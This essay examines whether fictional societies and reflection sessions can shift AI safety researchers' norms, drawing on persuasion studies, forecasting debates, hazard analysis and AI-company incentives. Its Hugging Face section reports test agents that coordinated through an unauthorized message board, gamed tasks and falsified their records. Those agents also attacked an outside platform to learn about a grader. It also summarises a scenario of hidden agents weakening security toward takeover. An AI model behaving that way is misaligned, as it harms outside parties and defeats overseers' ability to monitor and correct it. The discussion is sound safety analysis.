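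*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pair of experiments, in which people wrote stories about their own lives with an AI system. The system asks people about their circumstances, invents an event that affects them and predicts how it might unfold. The person then writes the story, and the AI suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In the first experiment, which had 1,007 participants, those using the system spent about six minutes writing about a medical appointment that funding cuts had delayed by 14 months. In the second, which had 894 participants, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

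Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story, or vignette, on the same general subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured how close the risk felt and whether people supported policies to address it. They reported the differences in standard deviations:

| Topic | Outcome | Compared with the vignette | Compared with unrelated writing |
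|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Feeling of closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | Feeling of closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 is substantial. If answers follow a normal distribution, it would move an average person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 71st percentile. It might still not have shown up in Field's survey, because a simple comparison of two groups of 22 would miss an effect that large more often than not.

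The risks felt closer to participants in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. For the second experiment, they also replaced two attitude questions with seven that were more sensitive, which makes the results harder to compare. Either way, making a risk feel closer did not reliably change what people wanted to do about it.

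Prior knowledge seems to have mattered as well. Among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 2 or below on a seven-point scale, co-writing shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the vignette. It made practically no difference among those who rated themselves higher, though most of them were probably far from being experts. On satellites, the more familiar participants did change their attitudes, so the pattern may not hold for every subject.

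*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a similar pattern with no fiction involved. It surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered theirs. There was no control group, and ten experts are too few to prove much. But it makes sense that an introduction to a subject mostly affects people who are new to it.

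A story about something unfamiliar, such as a society where patients decide when a medical AI is ready, might therefore affect AI safety researchers more than another story about catastrophe. But readers with technical knowledge may find it easy to dismiss a story that gets the details wrong.

### Eight weeks of argument

If five minutes of reading is too little, perhaps experts need more time and good opponents. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict the future, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2024). Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The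 typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes may not have come from the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the lack of agreement was not due to a failure to listen.

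An earlier, longer tournament by the same institute had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

These participants were arguing about the probability of catastrophe, which is central to many people's view of AI. A fictional society could address a smaller question, such as whether a safety team should interview users, and people may change their minds about that more easily. They may also change in ways that a probability does not capture. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with intellectual opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed and 24% reported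 that nobody's had. Another 41% said it was complicated, and some of them thought that each theory had evolved a bit or that they now knew when each side's intuition held. A fictional society could similarly leave a researcher with the same priorities but a clearer idea of when they apply.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would shift the views of both groups. This was one of the most informative questions they identified. They think the more likely reason is that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information, though deference to peers could also play a part. Either way, participants cared what their colleagues thought, which a person reading a story alone cannot find out.

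### What colleagues learn from a shared session

Suppose all 20 members of the safety team separately read about a fictional society, and each decides that the team should accept interviews as evidence. Like the ten maintainers, each member would still believe that all their colleagues follow the old rule ($E_i = 1$) and that those colleagues expect them to follow it too ($N_i = 1$).

If they discuss it together, and three people say they would welcome interviews in the next safety report, each silent member can see that three of their 19 colleagues no longer expect them to rely on tests alone. $N_i$ falls to 16/19, or about 84%. Since a person complies only while both conditions hold, this could be enough to free someone whose threshold $b_i$ is 90%. $E_i$ stays at 1 until somebody submits a report with interviews, because people have to see different behavior before they believe that the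 practice has changed.

This is probably why a single conversation often does little. Some participants in Hellman and colleagues' workshops fell back into developer-centric habits soon after criticizing them together. Paluck's listeners, by contrast, lived in the same community, met every month for a year, and could notice between episodes whether anyone had started speaking up.

The Husia and Reetar interviews were held in private and had none of this. The As-If Machine goes further by giving each person a different story to make it more affecting, so colleagues who used it would have no common story to talk about.

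Bringing people together can also backfire because, as Paluck notes, group discussion sometimes exaggerates what a group already believes. If the first person to speak jokes about the fictional society and everyone laughs, a researcher who had quietly agreed with the fiction will conclude that the old expectation is as strong as ever, and may be less willing to challenge it than before the session.

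## What changes when the risk is catastrophe rather than poor usability?

When an open source project releases a program with a confusing menu, some users who get stuck will complain, and the developers can move the menu in the next release. Husia and Reetar could leave contributors with open questions partly because a project that drew the wrong lesson from them would soon hear about it from its users. A safety team that draws the wrong lesson about a catastrophic risk might not find out until it is too late, if at all.

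### Mistakes that leave nobody to complain

Suppose every release of a product has a 1% chance of a serious failure, regardless of what happened before. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ releases is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 40% for 50 releases. If a failure means a broken menu, this is a good record, and the developers learn something whenever one occurs. If a failure means human extinction, it is a terrible record, but nobody could tell by looking at the releases so far. Both products would have the same history of releases that went fine.

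A lack of reported failures is also harder to interpret when the risk is extinction. If thousands of people use a software menu and nobody complains, the menu probably works. But people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however large the risk was. Past survival is therefore weak evidence that future systems are safe, especially if they are more capable than any before them.

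This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because most AI failures fall well short of extinction and people survive to report and investigate them. Aviation became much safer partly because investigators studied crashes that killed everyone on board. Usability problems, meanwhile, can go uncorrected for years when open source projects ignore complaints. Still, a researcher who misjudges the risk of extinction can discover the mistake only through smaller incidents. Those incidents have to come early enough, and resemble the larger danger closely enough, for anyone to learn the right lesson.

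### Ambiguity and hazard analysis

Speculative designers often leave the meaning of their work open on purpose. Bill Gaver, Jacob Beaver and Steve Benford made the best-known case for this in 2003. They argued that ambiguity, which designers of computer systems usually treat as a fault, can be a resource because people who cannot tell what something means have to interpret it for themselves. They distinguished ambiguous information, such as a blurred picture, from ambiguous context, where an object could belong to more than one setting, and ambiguous relationships, where people are unsure how they would feel about having the object in their lives. Husia mostly relies on the last kind. The text does not settle whether Husia is a good place, so readers have to work out whether they would want to live there.

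A debate like this can stay open for as long as people find it interesting, but a company with a finished AI model has to release it, change it or hold it back. Waiting for the debate to end means holding it back. Whoever makes that decision needs more definite guidance than an interesting question provides.

In a hazard analysis, engineers must identify a specific loss that a system could cause, a causal path to that loss, and a control that would block the path. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), asking how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning and what they thought of two safety engineering techniques. The practitioners thought the techniques could bring useful structure to their work but expected difficulty fitting them into a fast-moving industry.

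In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break a system into parts or steps and ask how each could fail. In the classic form, they score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Suppose a confusing consent screen gets 3 for severity, 9 for likelihood and 5 for detection, for a total of 135. An AI system that could escape its test and kill everyone might get 10, 1 and 10, for a total of 100. The consent screen would take priority because extinction's severity score is only about three times as high. A team using FMEA for catastrophic risks would have to handle the highest severity scores separately, as many engineers do.

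The other technique, system theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for ways that people and machines could fail to keep a system in a safe state. It can therefore find dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. Rismani and colleagues note that STPA does not focus on how likely a risk is. This avoids FMEA's problem with multiplication, but someone still has to decide which hazards deserve the most money and attention.

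### One concern, two methods

One concern is that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could escape a test and harm someone uninvolved. A designer might respond by inventing a town called Velm, where a laboratory may test a powerful machine only if a neighbor is in the room. The neighbor does not understand the machine but holds the switch, and can stop the test for any reason. The story follows a young technician whose harmless experiment has just been stopped for the fourth time by a nervous baker.

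A safety researcher might laugh at the baker and then wonder why nobody outside their own company knows when a dangerous test is about to start. They might also ask, perhaps for the first time, whether someone should need expertise to stop a test and how many false alarms would be worth tolerating. But the story contains no answers to these questions and no evidence that a baker would notice anything wrong.

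An analyst using STPA would turn the same concern into something like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the loss | Agents gain access to another company's private data |
| Name the dangerous state | Agents under test can reach computers outside the test |
| Draw who or what controls the system | Network controls restrict the agents, alerts inform the staff, and the staff can stop the test |
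| Look for unsafe actions or omissions | The staff let the test continue after an alert |
| Explain how this could happen | The staff mistake the alert for a minor fault |
| Set a requirement | Such an alert stops the test until somebody has investigated it |

Engineers can check whether this control works by triggering a false alert and seeing whether the test stops. But the analysis covers only paths to losses that somebody has listed. The other company also never agreed to bear the risk. The reader of Velm may well have noticed this, but an analyst who lists only stolen data as a loss would have no reason to address it.

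The premortem, a technique popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, has something in common with both. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. The leader fixes the outcome, as analysts do when they name a loss in a hazard analysis, but the team is free to imagine the causes. For the test described above, the leader might say that agents have broken into another company's computers and ask the team to explain why.

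The premortem could be particularly useful when a bad norm persists because people don't speak up. It makes criticizing the plan part of the assignment, so if three team members independently write that nobody would dare to stop an expensive test, the team learns that the worry is common.

The evidence that a premortem finds the right problems is weaker. Klein drew on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave longer explanations for an event when told that it had definitely happened. Longer explanations may include more of the true causes, but also more false ones. A premortem also cannot show how likely the failure is, because the leader tells everyone to assume it.

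### How stories distort probability

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to also explain the imagined result made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

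In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major postseason game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. So the effect may not appear in every measure, even of the same season.

Imagining an event repeatedly seems to make it more plausible mostly when the event is emotional. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine pleasant, unpleasant and neutral encounters with people they knew, and later rate how plausible each was from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters that they imagined once that day averaged 2.27, while those they imagined four times averaged 2.77. Pleasant encounters also became more plausible, but the small increase for neutral ones could easily be due to chance.

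The students at first found the unpleasant events less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition only brought the two level, so they may have been correcting an underestimate. But they had learned nothing new about their friends between the first and fourth attempts. Similarly, a researcher who has played through a frightening scenario such as *AI 2027* four times may find it more plausible without any new evidence about AI. This is an extrapolation, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is very different from the plausibility of an argument with a friend.

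Detail causes a separate problem. Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

People often judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the conjunction fallacy. In one example, a group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion explained the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

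Suppose a scenario has five steps. A company automates its research, its AI agents secretly set up a system beyond its control, the company's monitoring misses this, governments react too slowly, and the agents take power. If each step has an 80% chance of following the previous ones, the whole sequence has a probability of

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. If the writer adds a sixth step with the same 80% chance, such as a rival company catching up, the story may become more gripping, but its probability falls to about 26%. This does not mean that an AI takeover itself has a probability of 26%. It could happen in many other ways, and their probabilities would add to the total. Readers can therefore be too confident in one detailed scenario while underestimating the danger overall.

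Detailed scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which political experts worked through such scenarios, including some about the future of Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", flexible thinkers who drew on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They gave too much probability to every scenario because they were willing to take each one seriously.

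Stories can also affect people who know they are false. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people respond to talk of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*. They treat the film like a historical case that happened somewhere else, even though they do not believe it is a prophecy. Knowing about the fallacy does not reliably prevent it. Yudkowsky recalls once defending a claim about brain implants by pointing out that a character in a novel had lost most of their hardware, then realizing that the character had never existed.

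Yudkowsky argues that even careful science fiction is a poor substitute for forecasting, because a story has to pick one future. A forecaster can give a 30% chance to one weapon and 20% to another, but a storyteller has to choose which one the hero carries. People who ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skip most of the work, which is finding a reason to consider that particular future at all. Yudkowsky calls that future a 100-bit proposition. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits would pick out one future from about $10^{30}$ equally likely ones.

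Fictional societies are not meant as forecasts, so this objection applies to them only if people use them as evidence, which could easily happen. Someone who remembers the baker in Velm stopping a dangerous machine might feel that neighbors had proved good at this, when a writer had simply decided they would be. Yudkowsky worries most that borrowing other people's imaginary worlds stops people from using their own imaginations. That would defeat the purpose of speculative design, and it is a good reason not to rely on one memorable society for years.

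### When scenarios help

Other research is more favorable. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported in 1993 that working with several scenarios led management students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so widening them should reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker thought scenarios used one bias to counter another. A detailed story seems more probable than it should, so people take seriously a future they would otherwise dismiss.

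In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning also reduced framing effects, where people choose differently depending on whether the same result is described as a gain or a loss. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports experiments in which mock jurors gave more weight to the possibility that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. This improved their judgment only if they would otherwise have given coincidence too little weight.

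These findings are compatible with Tetlock's. Scenarios seem to make people take more possibilities seriously, which helps people who were too sure of one future but can worsen estimates that were already reasonable. AI safety probably includes both kinds of people. The worried and skeptical forecasters who argued for eight weeks remained so far apart that at least one group must have been badly wrong, and more scenarios would not reveal which one. Forecasters could at least check that their probabilities for incompatible futures add up to no more than 100%.

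### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

Some critics think that this sort of speculation should not guide ethics. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized philosophers and journalists who wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement for using "if-and-then" arguments, which begin with something that might become possible and end with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. Nordmann accepts, for instance, that if we could ever stop people from aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. He objects when this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, because nobody knows whether the research will ever succeed.

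Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional" and objects that it passes off remote possibilities as foresight, wastes scarce ethical concern on incredible futures when current technologies need attention, and raises questions that Nordmann considers unintelligible. Nordmann contrasts this reasoning with a warning that the Netherlands will be underwater within decades if global warming continues. People respond to that warning by asking whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, and they can investigate both questions now.

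AI safety's version of the argument is that if superintelligent AI could kill everyone, researchers should not spend time interviewing nurses about the software on their ward. That conclusion holds only if superintelligence is likely enough and soon enough, and if the interviews would do little to prevent the disaster.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that concern about speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should focus on whatever matters most, even if that is an unlikely problem in the distant future. She argued that if ethicists ignored speculative scenarios, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. Roache also pointed out that, under cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance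 of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, more than a disaster certain to kill a million.

This is a strong answer to the complaint about scarce concern. But Roache explicitly set aside Nordmann's complaint that speculative writing makes scenarios seem more probable than they are, and the psychological research makes his complaint harder to ignore. If a vivid story raises someone's estimate of the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, their expected death toll rises from 8 million to 80 million, although the actual risk is the same. Roache is right that a low probability should not rule out a subject, but people who compare subjects by expected harm need probabilities, and stories are a bad way to get them.

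### After the attack on Hugging Face

Nordmann's objection is weaker once part of the "if" has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

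Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had inferred from a published paper that an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject such answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader, which OpenAI was not actually using. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their tasks. They also tried to falsify their records, and about 7% of those METR examined contained small but successful falsifications.

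So researchers can now ask why these AI agents coordinated, deceived an evaluator and attacked outsiders, and whether changes in training or monitoring would prevent it. These are questions about the present, like the ones Nordmann thought the Dutch should ask about global warming, and they don't depend on assuming that agents might someday do such things.

The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm, or how their behavior arose in training. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more records than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that were often unreliable. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. To Cotra, the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier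 to a full AI takeover. Cotra thought agents would likely be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months, and described how this could lead to a takeover, with the agents recruiting newer models and weakening the company's security while governments came to depend on its systems.

This argument starts from observed behavior but then depends on a sequence of further steps, and each added step still lowers the probability of the whole. But the later steps may be quite likely if the earlier ones succeed, since a hidden group of agents that had weakened the company's monitoring would find it easier to stay hidden. Cotra also warns that such groups could cover their tracks better in future, so there may not be another warning this clear. If that is right, it would be dangerous to wait for more incidents before deciding whether the argument is correct.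 Nordmann's advice to concentrate on what is already happening works best when the early stages of a problem are visible.

The attack also shows how much developers can depend on the people they affect to learn of harm they have caused. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, four days after the victim had reported the harm. Nobody would be left to report an extinction, but victims could report many of the lesser harms leading up to it.

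### Finding questions and answering them

The best defense of reflection is that it can reveal losses a hazard analysis left out. In STPA, analysts begin by listing losses that would be unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. The list depends on who they think has a stake. If they consider only the company, its customers and the victims of a terrorist attack, they will miss harms to anyone else, however good their engineering is.

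Hazard analysis can handle social harms once someone decides to look for them. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image AI systems. Neither technique was designed to examine social and ethical risks, but both uncovered some. The researchers found hazards in how models, teams and users interacted, as well as in individual models. This suggests that analysts could consider a wider range of harms without giving up a rigorous method.

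Fiction could help safety teams consider a wider range of harms. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation about technology can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Suppose a safety team plans to shut down a medical AI system immediately if it behaves suspiciously. The team reads about a fictional society where patients decide when such a system is ready, and one member asks what a shutdown would do to patients who already depend on theirs. The team can now list the harm the shutdown could cause those patients as a loss and design a backup.

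The story is useful up to that point, but the team cannot use it to determine how often the system will behave suspiciously, how many patients would suffer, or whether nurses could take over within ten minutes. The team would need operating records and a practice shutdown to find out. It would also need technical evidence to assess the risk of an attack by the AI system itself.

It would therefore be unfair to reject speculative design because it produces no probabilities or tested controls. Johnson and Romanis (2023) make a similar point about speculative work on medicine in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, arguing that judging all of bioethics by the same standard of impact may inappropriately limit it. But people can ask for evidence that a fictional society helps a team notice important losses that it would have missed in an ordinary hazard analysis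 or a premortem. The fiction adds very little if the team would have thought of the patients anyway.

Unasked questions are also only one reason safety fails. OpenAI reports that the controls on its tests reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and it describes the coordination between agents as unexpected. Before the tests, a story about isolated prisoners passing notes might have prompted somebody to ask whether the agents could communicate. But an internal team saw an agent using a message board around May 26, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, staff investigating an alert linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

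## Who has the power to act on what a session reveals?

The effect of a changed norm depends on what the people who share it control. Suppose twenty safety researchers discuss the town of Velm and agree that outsiders should know when a dangerous test is about to start. They have changed a norm within their team, but their company's lawyers may still forbid them to tell anyone.

### Leaving with the code

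Open source contributors have a lot of power because the license lets anyone copy the code and continue it as a separate project, known as a fork. In 2014, contributors unhappy with how the company Joyent was running Node.js, a popular tool for writing server software, forked it as io.js. The two projects merged the next year under an independent foundation. The contributors didn't need Joyent's permission to leave, and leaving probably gave them more influence than further complaints would have.

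Forks are less useful to designers than to developers, because designers who leave a project over its treatment of users need developers to leave with them to write and maintain the code. But if Husia won over even three or four developers, they could start a project that valued design, and they wouldn't need anyone's permission.

A safety team at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, cannot fork those models because the company owns them and keeps them secret. Training a rival model takes enormous computing power. The closest equivalent to a fork is leaving to found another company, as former OpenAI employees did when they started Anthropic in 2021. This gave them control over their own models, but it also added a competitor to a race that many safety researchers consider dangerous.

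Company leaders do not fully control releases either. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Researchers who want different release rules might therefore have more success persuading officials than persuading their own managers.

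### What happened to ethics staff

Technology companies have employed people to question their assumptions before. The main studies of these employees are several years old and mostly cover ethics staff at large companies, so they may not describe safety teams at today's AI companies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Most had strong technical backgrounds, and nearly all led teams or held senior positions.

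The ethics staff whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed knew what was wrong. One explained that colleagues were rewarded for revenue, product launches and the time users spent on products. When ethics staff met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. Another interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it, which made ethics work easier to justify as protection for the company. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that companies were shaping ethics work to fit the same business thinking it was supposed to challenge. In their summary, they warn that the industry's belief in meritocracy, technical solutions and markets could absorb ethics work.

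The anthropologist Jarrett Zigon's idea of a "moral breakdown" helps explain why reflection might fade. In a moral breakdown, people can no longer take their usual way of life for granted and start to question it. Nobody can live like that for long, so people return to a routine, ideally a better one. Speculative designers try to cause a small moral breakdown. But employees who leave a workshop with questions return to a routine that their company designed, with the same launch dates and performance reviews.

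Later studies found similar obstacles. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues reported that employees trying to establish AI ethics practices struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, to express ethics in the metrics managers used, and to keep useful relationships when teams were repeatedly reorganized. Employees who raised concerns took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalized groups. Richmond Wong's 2021 findings on user experience professionals were slightly more encouraging. They practiced "soft resistance", pushing for attention to social values while presenting this as ordinary business. This allowed them to make some changes, but only ones that still made sense to the business.

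Safety staff at AI companies may have more influence, because safety is closer to the company's stated purpose. Some of the most worried people are also very senior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. So an AI company can act on a safety concern even when this slows its own work. But OpenAI did so after a public attack on another company, which is a much stronger prompt than a workshop.

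### Did the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* lack awareness?

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the public list shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the letter the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

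The signers included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. These people already saw the danger without the help of a story. They wrote that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Leo Gao, a signer from OpenAI, said that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, so they have to coordinate.

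Some signers also questioned developers' authority. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, strongly agreed with the company's stated view that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress. That view directly challenges a possible developer-centric norm in AI safety, and Wolfe expressed it without the help of a fictional society.

The letter probably changed what employees believed about one another. Someone who had assumed their colleagues would resent any talk of slowing down could now see hundreds of names. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was glad to see "consensus across labs". Even anonymous signatures helped, because they added to the total.

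But the consensus was vaguer than a reader might assume from the number of names. Nate Soares complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while signers might mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was wise, since it let people with different views sign. As a result, an employee who sees a colleague's name on the list does not learn how worried that colleague is or what they would give up.

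The letter is evidence that its signers are aware of the problem, but it doesn't show that everyone at these companies is. Andrew Trask divided the number of signers by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The employee totals include people who do not work on AI development, and people may have many reasons other than disagreement for not signing. Some of the signers' colleagues may never have thought seriously about what they are building, and a session might do more for them than for the signers.

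### When would a company slow down?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. If the comparison is accurate, learning that a rival is willing to slow down gives a company no reason to do the same, because the rival's restraint makes the race easier to win.

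A simple model shows what would have to change. Suppose a company values an outcome at 3 if it and its rival both slow down, at 1 if both race, at 0 if it slows down alone, and at $w$ if it races while the rival slows down. If it believes there is a probability $q$ that the rival will slow down, then slowing down is the better choice when

$$3q > wq + (1-q), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q(4-w) > 1$$

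If $w$ is 4, the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. It prefers winning alone to slowing down together, and the left side of the second inequality is 0, so it always races. If its leaders decide that racing ahead would endanger them too, and $w$ falls to 2, they will slow down as long as they think the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Reflection could lower $w$, for instance if Gwern's question about what the winner would do next made a leader doubt that winning was safe. But a leader can learn little about $q$ from reflection, because $q$ depends on what the rival is doing. Companies and governments would need inspections, monitoring of computing power or some other way to check what rivals are doing. The signers were asking mainly for help with such checks, which a workshop cannot provide.

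The model leaves out a lot, including investors, antitrust law (which a signer from OpenAI mentioned as an obstacle) and disagreements within companies. It also describes only decisions that depend on a rival. Many developer-centric practices do not:

| Change in practice | Who could make it | What could still prevent it once researchers agree |
|---|---|---|
| A safety team accepts interviews as evidence in its own reviews | The team and its manager | Lack of time, money or training |
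| A conference expects independent checks of safety claims | Its organizers and reviewers | Researchers can submit their papers elsewhere |
| A company warns outsiders before a dangerous test | Its leaders | Secrecy and legal risk |
| A company slows down development | Its leaders or the government | Rivals may keep going |

A fictional society is most likely to change something in the first row, where participants can act on their conclusions the following week. It would be least effective in the last row, which bears most directly on catastrophe.

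### Less time to change a norm

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After examining internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

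The speed of AI progress matters for any method that works slowly. The Rwandan radio drama took a year of monthly meetings to produce its effects. If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a year-long program for safety researchers would have to keep up with what used to be two years of progress, or between 13 and 35 months using the two ends of METR's range. A norm about how to test AI models could be out of date by the time people adopted it.

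The pace may also keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training models and running experiments. Cotra roughly estimates that AI has made the researchers' labor about ten times as productive, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally reported. If so, AI systems are doing much of what these researchers used to do, and the norms of human colleagues directly govern a shrinking part of the work.

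Hurry can be one of the assumptions a team needs to question, even when the team reasonably feels it has no time for fiction. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how organizations in a permanent rush save time by cutting safety work. Since the US Navy introduced a program to check the quality of work on its submarines' hulls, the only covered vessel it has lost in an accident is the *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. A safety team that keeps postponing reflection until things calm down may have the same habit.

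Amodei's position shows how little a leader's awareness can achieve by itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on September 12, during METR's study, he called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because most of Anthropic's acceleration happened before the call, and a person can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do it alone. But if the head of a company cannot or will not slow it down alone, a junior researcher who has just read about Husia certainly can't.

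People outside the company also have less evidence to reflect on. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing the details might accelerate the race. But the removal means that almost no one except the company's own staff can judge the evidence in full.

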